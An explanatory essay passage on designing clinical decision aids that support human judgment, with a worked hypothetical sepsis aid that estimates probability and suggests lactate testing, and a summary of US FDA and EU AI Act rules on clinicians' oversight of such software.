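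The aid should show how uncertain its estimate is. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with instructor pilots and a simulated aid for in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the system's confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and more often reversed a wrong response. The main difficulty is that a model can report high confidence in a wrong estimate. A stated probability of 80 per cent is useful only if the model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives that figure, and the hospital has to check this on its own patients. Users may also ignore a correct warning because the reported confidence is low.

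Users should be able to see and change the threshold for a warning or recommendation. The change from an eastern to a western route on Layton's third flight and the red warning about Berlin's runways show how much can depend on this setting. However, an adjustable threshold also lets people get the answer they want. Some of Zhang and colleagues' pilots relaxed the criteria until the software recommended the airport they already preferred, then took its recommendation as confirmation. A hospital could reduce this risk by setting a standard threshold and asking doctors to record their reasons for changing it.

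Where time allows, the software should ask for the person's view before giving its own. AIDA's results and the experiments on over-reliance support this order, but the 2025 trial found no advantage in it. Answering first takes effort and can make people reject good advice. This order suits decisions that are uncertain and serious enough to justify a second opinion, but would be a nuisance for routine prescriptions.

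Software should have less authority where its errors would be serious and hard to spot. This follows the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and Manzey's finding that students checked less thoroughly when the aid also carried out the repair gives it some support. The strongest argument is the practical one that someone can stop a wrong action only if she notices the error in time. Limiting the software's authority causes delay and loses the benefit of adjustments too frequent for a person to approve. Requiring approval also achieves little if people approve everything, so a hospital has to find out whether its staff ever refuse.

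### A sepsis aid, step by step

A hypothetical sepsis aid shows how the principles can be combined. Suppose a 67-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. Her heart rate and temperature have risen since the morning, which could mean sepsis or an ordinary reaction to the operation.

The software automatically collects the patient's vital signs and blood results. It then asks the nurse whether the patient is more confused than yesterday and whether the wound looks infected, which sensors cannot determine. The nurse answers each question with one tap. The software leaves out clues that only reflect what staff already suspect, such as an order for a blood culture.

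Next, the software combines the cues into a 14 per cent probability of sepsis. Before showing this figure, it prompts the doctor to rate sepsis as unlikely, possible or likely. If the patient's blood pressure fell sharply, the software would skip this step and sound an alarm at once, because a few minutes could then matter more than an independent opinion.

The doctor answers "possible". The screen then shows the 14 per cent estimate. It gives a range of 8 to 22 per cent because nobody has measured the patient's lactate, which often builds up in the blood during sepsis. It also lists the findings for sepsis (fast breathing and new confusion) and against it (a clean wound and a fever that is common after surgery) beside the estimate.

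The screen also shows the treatment threshold of 10 per cent that the hospital's specialists have agreed on. The estimate is above the threshold, but part of its range is below it, so the software looks for a test that could show whether the true value is above or below 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues cite a proposal to redesign a real sepsis aid so that it similarly suggests laboratory tests to reduce uncertainty about the patient.

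Suppose lactate is high in 60 per cent of such patients with sepsis and 15 per cent of those without. The odds are now 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.163. A high result would multiply them by 0.60 / 0.15 and a normal one by 0.40 / 0.85:

high lactate: 0.163 × 4 = 0.65, or a probability of 39 per cent

normal lactate: 0.163 × 0.47 = 0.077, or a probability of 7 per cent

The two possible results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the test is worth doing. Taking a little blood is cheap and safe, so the hospital lets the software order the test on its own. The hospital doesn't let it order antibiotics, because the wrong drug could cause a severe allergic reaction, and it might be days before anyone noticed that the patient never needed it.

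The lactate is high. The doctor could raise the threshold if the patient had a special reason to avoid antibiotics, but she has none, so the doctor orders them. The software now acts as a critic, commenting if the doctor has chosen a drug to which the patient is allergic and showing nothing if the order is sound. The hospital records the doctor's first opinion, the software's estimate, the treatment and the eventual diagnosis. After some months it can check whether about 14 per cent of patients given an estimate of 14 per cent had the condition, and whether doctors who overrode the software were usually right.

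If the aid raised the question of sepsis for 30 patients a day and staff spent three minutes on each, they would spend an hour and a half a day on it, mostly on patients without sepsis. Only a trial could show whether the better decisions were worth that time. The simple alert that reduced deaths in Saudi hospitals required much less work from staff, so comparing the aid with that alert would be fairer than comparing it with no alert.

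### What the law requires

American and European law both expect clinicians to be able to judge an aid's output, but neither limits aids to diagnosis. In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, a health professional must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. The exemption covers recommendations about diagnosis and treatment, but not software that analyses medical images. Makers can still sell software that fails a condition, but they generally have to meet the rules for medical devices.

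The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the revision, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The requirement for independent review remains, and the FDA advises developers to meet it by explaining in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in tests.

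The FDA also holds that a clinician who must act immediately has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software for time-critical decisions therefore generally remains a device, and the hypothetical sepsis aid would probably be one. The distinction is sensible, but the condition only requires that a clinician be able to review the basis, and she may not do so carefully.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem more directly. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since doctors in Pakistan who had been taught to judge a language model's answers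 still did worse when its advice contained errors.

These duties do not yet apply, because the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding which emergency patients to treat first. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety certification, the category in which the Act placed many medical devices.
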